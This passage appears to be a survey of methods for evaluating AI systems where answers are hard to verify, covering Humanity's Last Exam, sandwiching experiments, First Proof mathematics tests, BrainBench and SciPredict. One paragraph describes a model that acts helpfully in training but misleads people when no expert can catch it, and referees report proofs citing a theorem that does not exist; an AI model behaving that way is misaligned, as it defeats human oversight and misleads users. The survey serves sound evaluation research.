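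A looser rule distorts the pool less. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions that contributors wrote around a workshop, a question qualified if at most three of five models answered it correctly. If every model has an even chance on a question and the attempts are independent, the question passes this rule 81% of the time, compared with 3% under a rule that all five must fail. The looser rule therefore keeps many questions of middling difficulty, and its scores better reflect a model's accuracy on such questions.

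A filter can also make a solver look overconfident. Suppose the model in the example reports 90% confidence on the easier questions and 10% on the harder ones, which is accurate across the whole pool. If its failures repeat exactly on a second attempt, it gets every question in the finished test wrong, including one in ten that it answers with 90% confidence. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, of 73 to 89 points, and took them as a sign that models confidently make things up. Part of the gap could come from the filter, since it selects a model's confident mistakes along with the questions that are hard for that model.

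A builder with a record of every question the filter rejected could correct for the filter by restoring the weight of the easier questions. This would be difficult for Humanity's Last Exam, because human reviewers saw only the questions that passed, so nobody reviewed the answer keys of the rest. The correction is unnecessary if the target tasks have gone through the same filter. For example, such an exam might be a fair guide for a company that gives a new model only the questions its old model got wrong.

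### Wrong answers in the key

When a question's key is wrong, a model that solves the question is marked as failing it, so the filter lets the question through. Suppose 4% of the candidates have wrong keys and the models fail all of these. If they also fail half of the sound questions, wrong keys make up

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5) ≈ 7.7%

of the questions that pass. If better models fail only a tenth of the sound questions, the share rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1), or about 29%. The better the models used as a filter, the more mistakes the reviewers have to catch. Writers also had a reason to get questions past the models, because the exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

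Medical exam questions show the same pattern. *FindTheFlaws* includes MedQA questions that models had failed, and on 97 of 319 (30%), neither of the two clinicians who tried the question agreed with the key. The clinicians may have been wrong on some hard questions, so 30% is not an estimate of the share of wrong keys. The rate of doubt is still much higher than the 7 in 198 for Diamond, which selected for agreement among specialists.

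After releasing the exam, Phan and colleagues opened a public review so that readers could report errors, and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of its answers. They also began HLE-Rolling, a version for continued updates. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive audit. Outside specialists judged each question's wording, answer and explanation, several models attempted it eight times, and a team at Alibaba made the final decision.

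Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed without changes. The team repaired another 1,143. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose or combined them. The team could not resolve the other 689, because the experts disagreed or because it lacked the necessary knowledge. Many of the defect categories concern the explanation, and others concern notation or missing conditions in the question, so a repaired question did not necessarily have a wrong answer.

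Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The best score in the original paper was 13.4%, so the errors had a large effect relative to the scores first reported. These gains probably overstate that effect, because Zhai and colleagues used the models' own attempts to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Changing an answer to one the models favour raises their scores whether or not it is right. People made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Alibaba also develops its own language models, called Qwen, which is a possible conflict of interest.

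*Benchmarks in Leipzig* treated a question that no model had solved as a possible sign of a mistake and sent it back to its author for another review. Writing out a full solution had already exposed mistakes in several cases, and many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. This process catches wrong answer keys that the models disagree with. It is less likely to catch a mistake that an author and the models share, because their matching answers give nobody a reason to look again.

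### Are laypeople and experts like humans and AI?

With a corrected expert answer key, researchers can measure how well laypeople supervise a model on questions that somebody understands. Extending the result to questions that nobody understands takes a further step, which Cotra argues may be small. If a method works in several fields and for people at several skill levels, always without help from the group above them, she sees no particular reason for it to stop working when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. The argument for Sycamore was similar, since agreement on a range of checkable circuits supported extrapolation to somewhat larger ones. Cotra's argument requires experiments at several skill levels, for example with school pupils, graduates and specialists each supervising a model that knows more than they do. Bowman and colleagues tested only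 one group of laypeople on each of two tasks.

Bowman and colleagues add that their participants have an able but untrustworthy assistant and no simple way to be certain of any decision, as people would with more capable systems. But in the experiment, an expert can catch the participants' mistakes before they do any harm, so a team can learn which methods fail.

Several objections concern how far the two gaps differ. One reader of Cotra's post compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but little law, and the lawyer knows the law but little about what the contract should achieve. The reader wrote that people have had this problem for centuries, and that an owner who knew the law would still usually get a better contract. Another reader pointed out that people largely agree on what makes medical advice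 good, while some decisions we may want to leave to AI systems have no agreed standard. Doctors can mark the advice in a sandwiching experiment only because of that agreement.

The knowledge these questions test may also differ from the knowledge that unverifiable tasks require. Most of what specialists know and laypeople don't is in textbooks and articles, where a language model learned much of it. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web, so the model had to some extent trained for the task. They expect supervision to matter most on tasks that differ substantially from a model's training. Go is an example of a larger gap. Cotra mentions that the program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that even top players couldn't reliably recognise as good, although the rules determine who won.

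A capable system might also behave differently when nobody can catch it. Cotra discusses the possibility that a model acts helpfully during training because it knows it is being trained, then causes harm later. Such a model could help laypeople on every question for which a specialist has the answer and mislead them on the rest. That would violate the sameness condition, and no score on exam questions would reveal it. Cotra is very unsure how much near-term experiments will help with this problem, but she expects milder forms of the behaviour to appear first, when researchers could study them.

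These objections weaken the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. If laypeople can't get right answers from a model on GPQA's Diamond questions, where specialists agree on nearly every answer, they are unlikely to do so on questions that no specialist can answer. A method that works on the Diamond questions may still fail on the harder questions it will eventually be used for.

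### When nobody can write the key

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare models on questions that humans can no longer answer. It relies on the fact that checking a claimed mistake can be easier than checking a whole solution. Confirming that a 50-page proof is valid may be infeasible, but checking whether one step follows from the previous one is often manageable.

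One model writes a question and answers it. The other models look for errors in the answer and defects in the question, and a single confirmed objection removes the question. If no objection is confirmed, another model answers the question, and the question's author either accepts that answer or points to a specific error, such as a counterexample or a failed calculation. A panel of uninvolved models votes on the objection. If they are not unanimous, a person decides, judging only the disputed point. An answer counts as correct if nobody proves an error in it, a standard Marro and colleagues call "critique-resilient correctness".

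They estimate difficulty from the results instead of asking experts to rate it. The probability that a model answers a question successfully is

1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

where β is the strength of the model and θ the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and when β is one unit higher, it is 73%. The difficulty is in turn the sum of a number for the author, which is high if that model tends to write hard questions, and a remainder for the individual question. Fitting the formula to all the results ranks the models both as solvers and as question writers.

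Marro and colleagues applied the method to mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the data, and they correlated well with scores on tests written by people. They also remained consistent when models weaker than those being judged replaced the human judges, which makes this a small supervision experiment as well.

The chemist also needs to know how often the best model is right, which a ranking does not show. The share of answers that survive criticism would usually overestimate this. If a model is right 60% of the time and its critics expose 70% of its errors, then 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 72% of its answers survive. Rankings could also be less accurate if stronger models make subtler errors, because critics would miss more of them. Marro and colleagues state that surviving criticism does not prove an answer correct and that better critics might find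 more errors.

The rule for admitting questions also filters them. It keeps a question only if the model that wrote it gives an answer in which no other model can establish an error, so it tends to leave out questions that are too hard for all the models. The method also requires wrong answers to contain errors that someone can point to and check. Wrong answers in mathematics and programming often do, but if the chemist's system wrongly says that a compound will bind to a protein, there may be no faulty step to find, and the laboratory would still have to make the compound to find out.

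## First Proof: research mathematics solved but not yet published

Marro and colleagues have language models supply the questions and do most of the judging. In First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians, people supply the questions and judge the answers. Most working mathematicians have proved a few results that have not yet appeared anywhere. Until a result appears, it provides a question with a known answer that no AI system can have read. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is when the whole batch of dough rises before it is shaped into loaves.

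The target tasks are questions that nobody has answered. A mathematician can in principle check an AI system's proof of such a result, but checking may take days or weeks, so it would help to know beforehand how often such proofs are right. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, describe the ideal test question as one that arose in a mathematician's own research and that the mathematician then solved, but whose solution has not reached the internet. They call their questions "sampled from the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on". The test questions would then match the target tasks in difficulty because the same process produces both, as with random numbers generated together with their factors. But contributors chose the questions rather than drawing them at random, and could choose only questions they had solved. The questions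 also test only one stage of research, proving a well-formed statement, and leave out choosing what to study and building the theory around it.

### February: ten questions without referees

The first batch had ten questions, from fields such as algebraic topology, stochastic analysis and numerical linear algebra. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, a limit the organisers set to suit what AI systems could then handle. Most were lemmas from larger works whose main results the organisers considered out of reach for those systems. The organisers tested roughly 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. A question was eligible if the models found no existing answer and could restate the problem from a one-page description. The organisers then published the ten questions, posted encrypted answers, and released the answers on 13 February, about a week later.

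Abouzaid and colleagues warned that the set was not a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and there was no formal grading scheme. Anyone could try the questions, and the reported results differed. When the organisers tested public models, the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two proofs survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI first claimed that six of its proofs were probably right, then withdrew one and revised the claim to at least five. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that all the models together had solved "maybe eight", among thousands of pages of garbage.

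These counts measure different things. The organisers gave each model one attempt. OpenAI used a model that was still in training, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. First Proof's rules barred human mathematical input. Choosing the best attempt can also greatly raise a score. If a system is right on 20% of independent attempts and someone who can recognise a correct proof picks from five, the success rate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. On an open question, the relevant figure is 20%, because picking the right attempt requires the same checking that the user hoped to avoid.

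Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organisers found some of the submitted proofs nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. The organisers set up a foundation and ran the next round themselves.

### June: four systems and thirty referees

For the second batch, contributors submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked each contributor to describe in writing, before the test, what was new in the proof and how hard the problem had been. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only through a service that kept no data. One outside expert refereed each human proof.

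The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem, and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times, for example to split a problem into steps and check the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service left one harness, ProofCouncil, without an answer to problem 6.

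Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees on each. The grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. A revision counted as minor if an expert could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

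One of those seven shows that the known answer can be incomplete. Problem 3 asked for which values of p a weighted sum of coin tosses, each landing heads with probability p, reaches its average with probability at least p. Its authors had proved this for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected it might hold up to 1/3, but thought proving that might be as hard as a conjecture open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved it for every p of the form 1/k and for 2/k with k at least 6. The referees accepted this as correct and new, although ProofCouncil missed the connection that the authors' own proof depends on.

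### October: negative scores

The third batch allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, and about 30 referees graded the results at Carnegie Mellon University a few days later. They scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A system that gave no answer scored zero, which could be better than its score for a bad proof.

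| Batch | System | Solutions submitted | Passed or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | 10 | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| June | Princeton Momus | 10 | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| October | MerLean | 10 | 4 |
| October | Anthropic Siege | 5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | 10 | 0 |

Each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system. Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), Kimi K3, and all of its solutions contained major errors. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven problems on its own, so the same model scored from 4 to 9 depending on the program around it. A user who wants to rely on a First Proof score therefore needs to run, and pay for, the program that produced it. According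 to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

The problems a system declines matter to someone who cannot check its answers. Siege submitted proofs for five of the ten problems, and three were right. GPT-6 Astra submitted proofs for all ten, and seven were right. The share of submitted proofs that are right, 60% for Siege and 70% for Astra, is a better guide to whether to believe a proof than the share of all problems solved, which is more useful for judging whether a system will help at all.

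### Easier or harder than an open question

First Proof scores are too high as estimates for open questions, because a person had already solved every question in the set. Mathematicians also work on lemmas that they fail to prove, and those never reach First Proof. Suppose that a mathematician proves 60% of the lemmas they try, and that a system can solve 70% of the proved lemmas and 20% of the rest. Its First Proof score would be 70%, though it would solve only half of all the lemmas the mathematician tried and 20% of those still open. The true gap is unknown, but it can be large. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra proved or disproved 3% of 68 open problems, which Adamczewski and Bloom had chosen partly for their difficulty.

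The limit on proof length probably also raises the scores, since an open question may have no short proof. The effect is uncertain because a short proof can still be hard to find. Richard Schwartz, who contributed problem 2 in June, had earlier used only undergraduate or early graduate mathematics to settle a conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years.

The wording of a question can also help the solver. Four of the ten June problems asked for a proof of a stated result, so the solver knew the result was true. On two of the others, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. Someone working on an open question does not know which side to try to prove or whether a proof exists, while anyone who enters First Proof knows that the contributor has a proof and roughly how long it can be.

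The contributors' choices have the opposite effect. In June the organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, which excluded the routine lemmas that fill most papers. A mathematician who wants help with such lemmas can expect a system to do better than its First Proof score. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this selection by drawing conjectures at random from recent papers, but nobody has answers to those conjectures when the test begins.

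The preliminary tests lower the scores too, as the admission filter did for Humanity's Last Exam. In April, contributors tried their candidate problems on ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the June batch. The organisers discarded only two candidates, both because a model had found a published result that settled the question or nearly did. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have solved both, putting them back would raise its score from 5 of 10 to 7 of 12, or 58%, so the filter had a small effect for that system. The tests were also a poor predictor of the result, since ChatGPT 5.5 solved none of the ten problems in April and the stronger ChatGPT 5.5 Pro later solved five.

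In the June results, Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. Schwartz had restated his theorem about paper Möbius bands in terms of a different kind of map, so that nobody could apply his published result directly. Three systems translated his proof into the new setting, some of it line by line, down to his labels for the parts of the figure. Two of the three never cited his paper. Open questions this close to a solved one tend not to stay open for long, so a set of open questions should contain fewer of them than First Proof does. This is another reason First Proof scores are too high as estimates of performance on open questions. Systems could also do more than translate. ProofCouncil solved problem 5, on the long-run behaviour of a randomly driven equation, by a different route from the original proof and proved a stronger intermediate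 result.

A First Proof score is therefore an upper estimate, perhaps much too high, of how well a model would do on questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. For a new lemma that no one has attempted, the errors partly cancel, so the score may be a fair guide.

### Comparing one batch with the next

First Proof publishes its problems and solutions after each test, so it needs ten new problems every time. Its organisers announced in October that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each answered two more problems correctly than in June. Referees passed six of ProofCouncil's solutions in June and nine in October, so the announcement seems to count as correct the June answer that ProofCouncil lost to the technical fault. Abouzaid and colleagues had thought it plausible that this answer, to problem 6, would have passed, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved that problem and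 ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on every other one.

A score on ten problems is imprecise. If each batch were a random draw from the same pool, the difference between 5 of 10 and 7 of 10 would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points, about as large as the difference itself. The increase from 6 to 9 would be about 1.6 standard errors. Comparisons within a batch are more reliable because the systems face the same problems.

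It is harder to tell whether the two sets came from the same pool. The contributors' difficulty statements might have helped, since one could compare systems on problems that took people a similar amount of time. Seven of the June statements include a time estimate.

| Problem | Field | Contributors' estimate | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
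| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | Stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 | Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Possibly years, or a short time for someone who knows Schwartz's proof | 3 of 4 |

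The time estimates hardly predict which problems the systems solved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the lattice problem, which had taken two mathematicians months of serious effort, but failed on Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry, which had taken him the equivalent of three or four working days. Seven problems are too few to detect a weak relationship, but they do show that two batches matched on human working time would not be matched in difficulty for an AI system. Even for people, Problem 2 has no single difficulty, because the time it takes depends on whether they have read a particular paper.

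Two changes in the rules probably made October harder than June. Longer proofs leave more places to go wrong, so raising the limit from 8 to 12 pages should lower an unchanged system's score. But the limit is a maximum, and the October problems need not have had longer proofs on average. Negative scoring discourages submitting doubtful proofs. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In June wrong proofs were not penalized, so Siege might have solved one or two more problems under those rules. If the October batch was harder, the scores understate the improvement since June. However, contributors also differed between batches, and the new ones may have brought problems that happened to suit the models.

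A direct way to compare the batches is to run one system on both. Jiang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran their own harness on both and reported complete solutions to nine problems in each, but they used GPT-5.6 Sol as the base model for the June problems and GPT-6 Astra for the October ones. They ran the June problems in September, with web searches blocked, when the solutions had been public for three months. Language models, not referees, judged the results, and the group let the harness continue past the time limit on problems it had not solved. Equal scores from two different models under these conditions do not show which batch was harder.

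First Proof could settle the matter by rerunning an old system on each new batch of problems before publishing it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's June run cost $117, so the computing would be cheap as long as OpenAI still offers the model, but the referees would have ten more proofs to read.

### What a known answer saves the referee

A program can grade GPQA using the known answers, but a known solution helps much less in grading First Proof because a problem can have many correct proofs. In June, systems found arguments different from the human ones on problems 3, 5 and 9. A referee can use the contributor's solution to reject an answer of "no" at once when the correct answer is "yes", but must still read a proof that reaches the right conclusion line by line.

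The 30 referees met for two days in June, which comes to about a day and a half of expert time per solution. They needed to know the field well. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, but it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error. On problem 4, the same model cited a paper by Guth for a theorem practically equivalent to the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. Referees repeatedly found solutions that explained the routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one.

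In the list of recommendations that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, the referees agreed on whether to pass or fail 38 of the 39 solutions. Their verdicts were not fully independent, because they worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, although each had to reach their own judgement.

Under the official rule, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. For 9 of those 17, at least one referee noted a mathematical error or gap to correct. An expert could fix these errors and gaps easily, but a reader who relies on the proof as it stands might prefer to count only the 8 solutions that passed without such a note.

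Models can do some of the checking, but how much depends on whether the reviewers also proposed the claims. In one version of their harness, Jiang and colleagues let the model instances that proposed claims also review them, and those instances rejected 3 of 831. A fresh instance then reviewed 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, which reduced the number of problems this version appeared to solve from seven to six. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true share of bad claims could be higher or lower than one in ten.

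A proof is harder to referee when there is no known proof to compare it with. In October OpenAI announced a solution to part of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. People who use AI systems on open questions cannot keep solutions short enough for referees to read in two days, as First Proof's organisers can.

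### Research questions without a proof

The same method works outside mathematics. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two AI papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for running experiments, and full web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the original authors then reviewed it. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

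The original authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions close to the original authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

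This design comes closer than First Proof to what researchers do, because the agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question. But the agent is given a question that had already led to a good paper, which makes the task easier than starting from nothing. The choice of reviewers makes it harder, because they knew that an AI had written the paper and may have preferred their own approach, on which they had spent months. In First Proof's June test, the referees did not know which system had written a solution, and they had to pass any correct proof, even one very different from the contributor's. Research papers have no such standard, so a reviewer's taste affects the result more. Kirgis and colleagues expect blind review to be worse, because conference reviewers are often not specialists in the exact question. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected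 about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Two rejections also leave the success rate very uncertain, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The low scores and the matching failures in the second run are better evidence of weakness than the number of rejections. Kirgis and colleagues could not add many more papers, because each needed experts on its exact question who had days to review it.

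## Predicting experiments published after a model was trained

First Proof's organisers needed mathematicians to hold back finished proofs. A builder can avoid this by using results published after the solver's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The builder describes the experiment, asks the model for the result as if nobody knew it, and scores the answer immediately. These tasks stand in for questions about experiments that nobody has run, such as the test of the chemist's unmade compound. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed using completed research in a similar way.

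### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result. The writer might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "decreases" with "increases", then adjust any later sentence that would reveal the change. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one.

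The 171 human experts, who averaged ten years' experience in neuroscience, read both versions and chose one. For the 15 language models, Luo and colleagues counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next word of a text. The models averaged 81.4% correct and the experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question raised the human score to 66.2%.

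A model trained on the original abstract would predict it better than the altered one. Luo and colleagues therefore compared how well each model predicted a passage, measured by perplexity, with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a model predicts a passage well but the passage compresses badly, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, articles in the training set scored much the same as articles outside it. The check would therefore probably miss an abstract that appeared only once in training, though it can detect a speech that appeared many times.

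Better evidence comes from a model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. Its largest version scored 72%, above the experts, so memorised answers can't explain all of the models' lead. They might explain some of the nine-point gap between this version and the models that scored 81.4%, but those models were also much larger.

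### Questions that are hard for people and hard for models

Luo and colleagues also checked whether people and models found the same questions hard. They measured difficulty for people by the share who answered correctly, and for a model by the gap in perplexity between the wrong and right versions. The rank correlation averaged 0.15 between a model and the experts, and 0.75 between two models.

The correlation of 0.15 is low partly because each expert saw only six of the 200 questions. Each question therefore received about five human answers, and the share of correct answers among five is a rough measure of difficulty. If experts' true success rates vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this noise would reduce a true correlation of about 0.21 to 0.15. If the standard deviation is only 10 points, the true correlation would be about 0.35, and human difficulty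 would still account for only about 12% of the variation in difficulty for a model.

Matching published experiments to unrun ones by how hard experts find them would therefore control little of what determines whether the model is right. First Proof's time estimates were a poor guide for the same reason. Difficulty for another model is a better guide, but Luo and colleagues' measure of it requires knowing which version is true, and nobody knows that for an experiment that hasn't been run. The size of the gap between the two versions' perplexities can be computed without knowing the answer. It measures the model's confidence, and on BrainBench the models were more often right when the gap was larger.

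### SciPredict

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results in *SciPredict*. Their team at Scale AI wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. The questions took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about 18 hours each. Two-fifths are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a written prediction or a number.

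| | BrainBench | SciPredict |
|---|---|---|
| Score from guessing | 50% | about 10% |
| Models | 81.4% on average | 14% to 26% |
| Experts | 63.4% | about 20% |
| Models, share known after allowing for guesses | 63% | 4% to 18% |
| Experts, share known after allowing for guesses | 27% | 11% |

The last two rows are for a hypothetical test-taker who knows some answers and guesses the rest. The models in SciPredict, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are far stronger than those Luo and colleagues used, such as Llama 2, so weaker models don't explain SciPredict's lower scores.

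The two studies also reached different results about confidence. Sehwag and colleagues asked models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A likely reason for the difference is that Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues used the ratings the models reported. People who use a model through a chat window usually see only reported confidence.

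Models did score higher on the SciPredict questions that *experts* rated as feasible and easy. This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.15 on BrainBench. The mix of formats may explain the difference, since people may rate multiple-choice questions as more feasible and models also do better on them. A considered rating may also carry more information than a few right or wrong answers. Either way, the finding is useful because experts can rate the feasibility of an experiment that nobody has run. A builder could group tasks by these ratings when reweighting a test score to fit the targets.

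### Why the two scores differ

The answer format probably explains much of the gap. One SciPredict question describes mice that have learned to fear a cage. While the fear fades, researchers use light to switch dopamine signals on or off in two parts of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The marking scheme lists seven findings, including that the fear fades faster when the signals are switched on in the rear part, and that switching them off in the front part has no reliable effect. If a model is right on each finding 80% of the time, the findings are independent, and a marker requires all seven, the model will pass about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). A BrainBench version would ask the model to choose between the true account and one with some directions reversed, so knowing one of the reversed findings would be enough to answer correctly.

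Numerical questions are stricter still. For a question about how far the output of an optical device drifts in 16 minutes, the accepted answers range from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. A physicist who predicted 7 would be marked wrong, despite having a good idea of what happens. Sehwag and colleagues also removed the options from their multiple-choice questions, and scores fell for nearly every model, though the experiments were the same.

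The better question format depends on the task it stands in for. The chemist wants to know whether a compound binds, so a question with two possible answers is closer in form, but a numerical question is closer for someone choosing a dose.

BrainBench also contains cues that would not exist for an experiment that hasn't been run. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they choose background sentences that lead up to it. The altered abstract keeps those sentences, so they fit the true result better than the false one. Luo and colleagues found that models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the altered results, and took this as evidence that the models combine the result with the background and methods. That is a fair interpretation, but the same drop would also occur if the background revealed the result.

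Models may also pick up cues that people miss, since perplexity adds up small differences over every word. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that even models trained on reversed text excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. This is consistent with the models having learned patterns in neuroscience, in how neuroscientists write, or both.

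SciPredict has fewer cues of this sort, because its writers describe the set-up separately and its reviewers removed questions whose set-up stated the answer. Some cues remain in the background facts that experts supplied for one version of the test. For a question on whether white-faced or brown capuchin monkeys are more tolerant of one another and better at puzzles, these facts mention the brown capuchins' "notable social tolerance". Such facts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average.

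The benchmarks also cover different kinds of experiments. BrainBench covers the headline findings of one journal in one field, and those findings may fit well with earlier work in that field. SciPredict covers 33 subfields and often asks about a particular measurement, and its questions were meant to be hard enough to distinguish between models. Someone building a benchmark could probably produce almost any score between 20% and 80% by changing the format and the choice of results, so neither benchmark's score is a general estimate of how well models predict experiments.

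### How later information leaks in

Both tests assume that the model knows nothing about the results. People who test models on forecasting have studied this assumption closely, because they often use past events instead of waiting for future ones, and try to limit the model to what people knew beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this fails.

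Sometimes a question's presence in the test reveals its answer. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In 2025 a tester collects old questions that now have answers. The queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer "yes" could not yet be known, and the question can only be in the test if the answer is "no". A solver that knows the test dates from 2025 can say 0% without knowing anything about her health, and its squared error is 0. An honest forecast of 40% has a squared error of 0.16 and looks worse.

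Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier forecasting test, and at least 10% of those in another, allowed a deduction like this. The effect on an average score is modest, since a solver that is right on 60% of ordinary questions would score 64% if a tenth of the questions leaked their answers. To prevent such leaks, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

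Search can also leak later information. Many forecasting systems search the web, and testers tell the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. But website owners often update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search rankings can also reflect later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Similarly, a model predicting an experiment could benefit if a search engine ranked an old paper highly because a later result had made it important.

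Sehwag and colleagues avoided this by turning off web search, but a scientist planning an experiment would normally let the model search. Their scores therefore apply to a model without search, and the same model may do better with access to the earlier literature.

The cutoff is uncertain. Developers publish it to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and later data can enter when they tune the model on people's preferences. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it the cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. Newspapers had reported plans for the meeting in October, so the date may have been a guess. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, since its weights can't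 contain anything later.

Some of SciPredict's questions would not count for some of the models it tested under the stricter rule. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, and the question about the optical device comes from a paper posted in May 2025. But leakage would normally raise scores, so scores of 14% to 26% suggest that there was little of it. The problem grows with time for BrainBench. The abstracts may be in the training data of any model trained on text from 2023 or later, so its score is not comparable with those of the models Luo and colleagues first tested.

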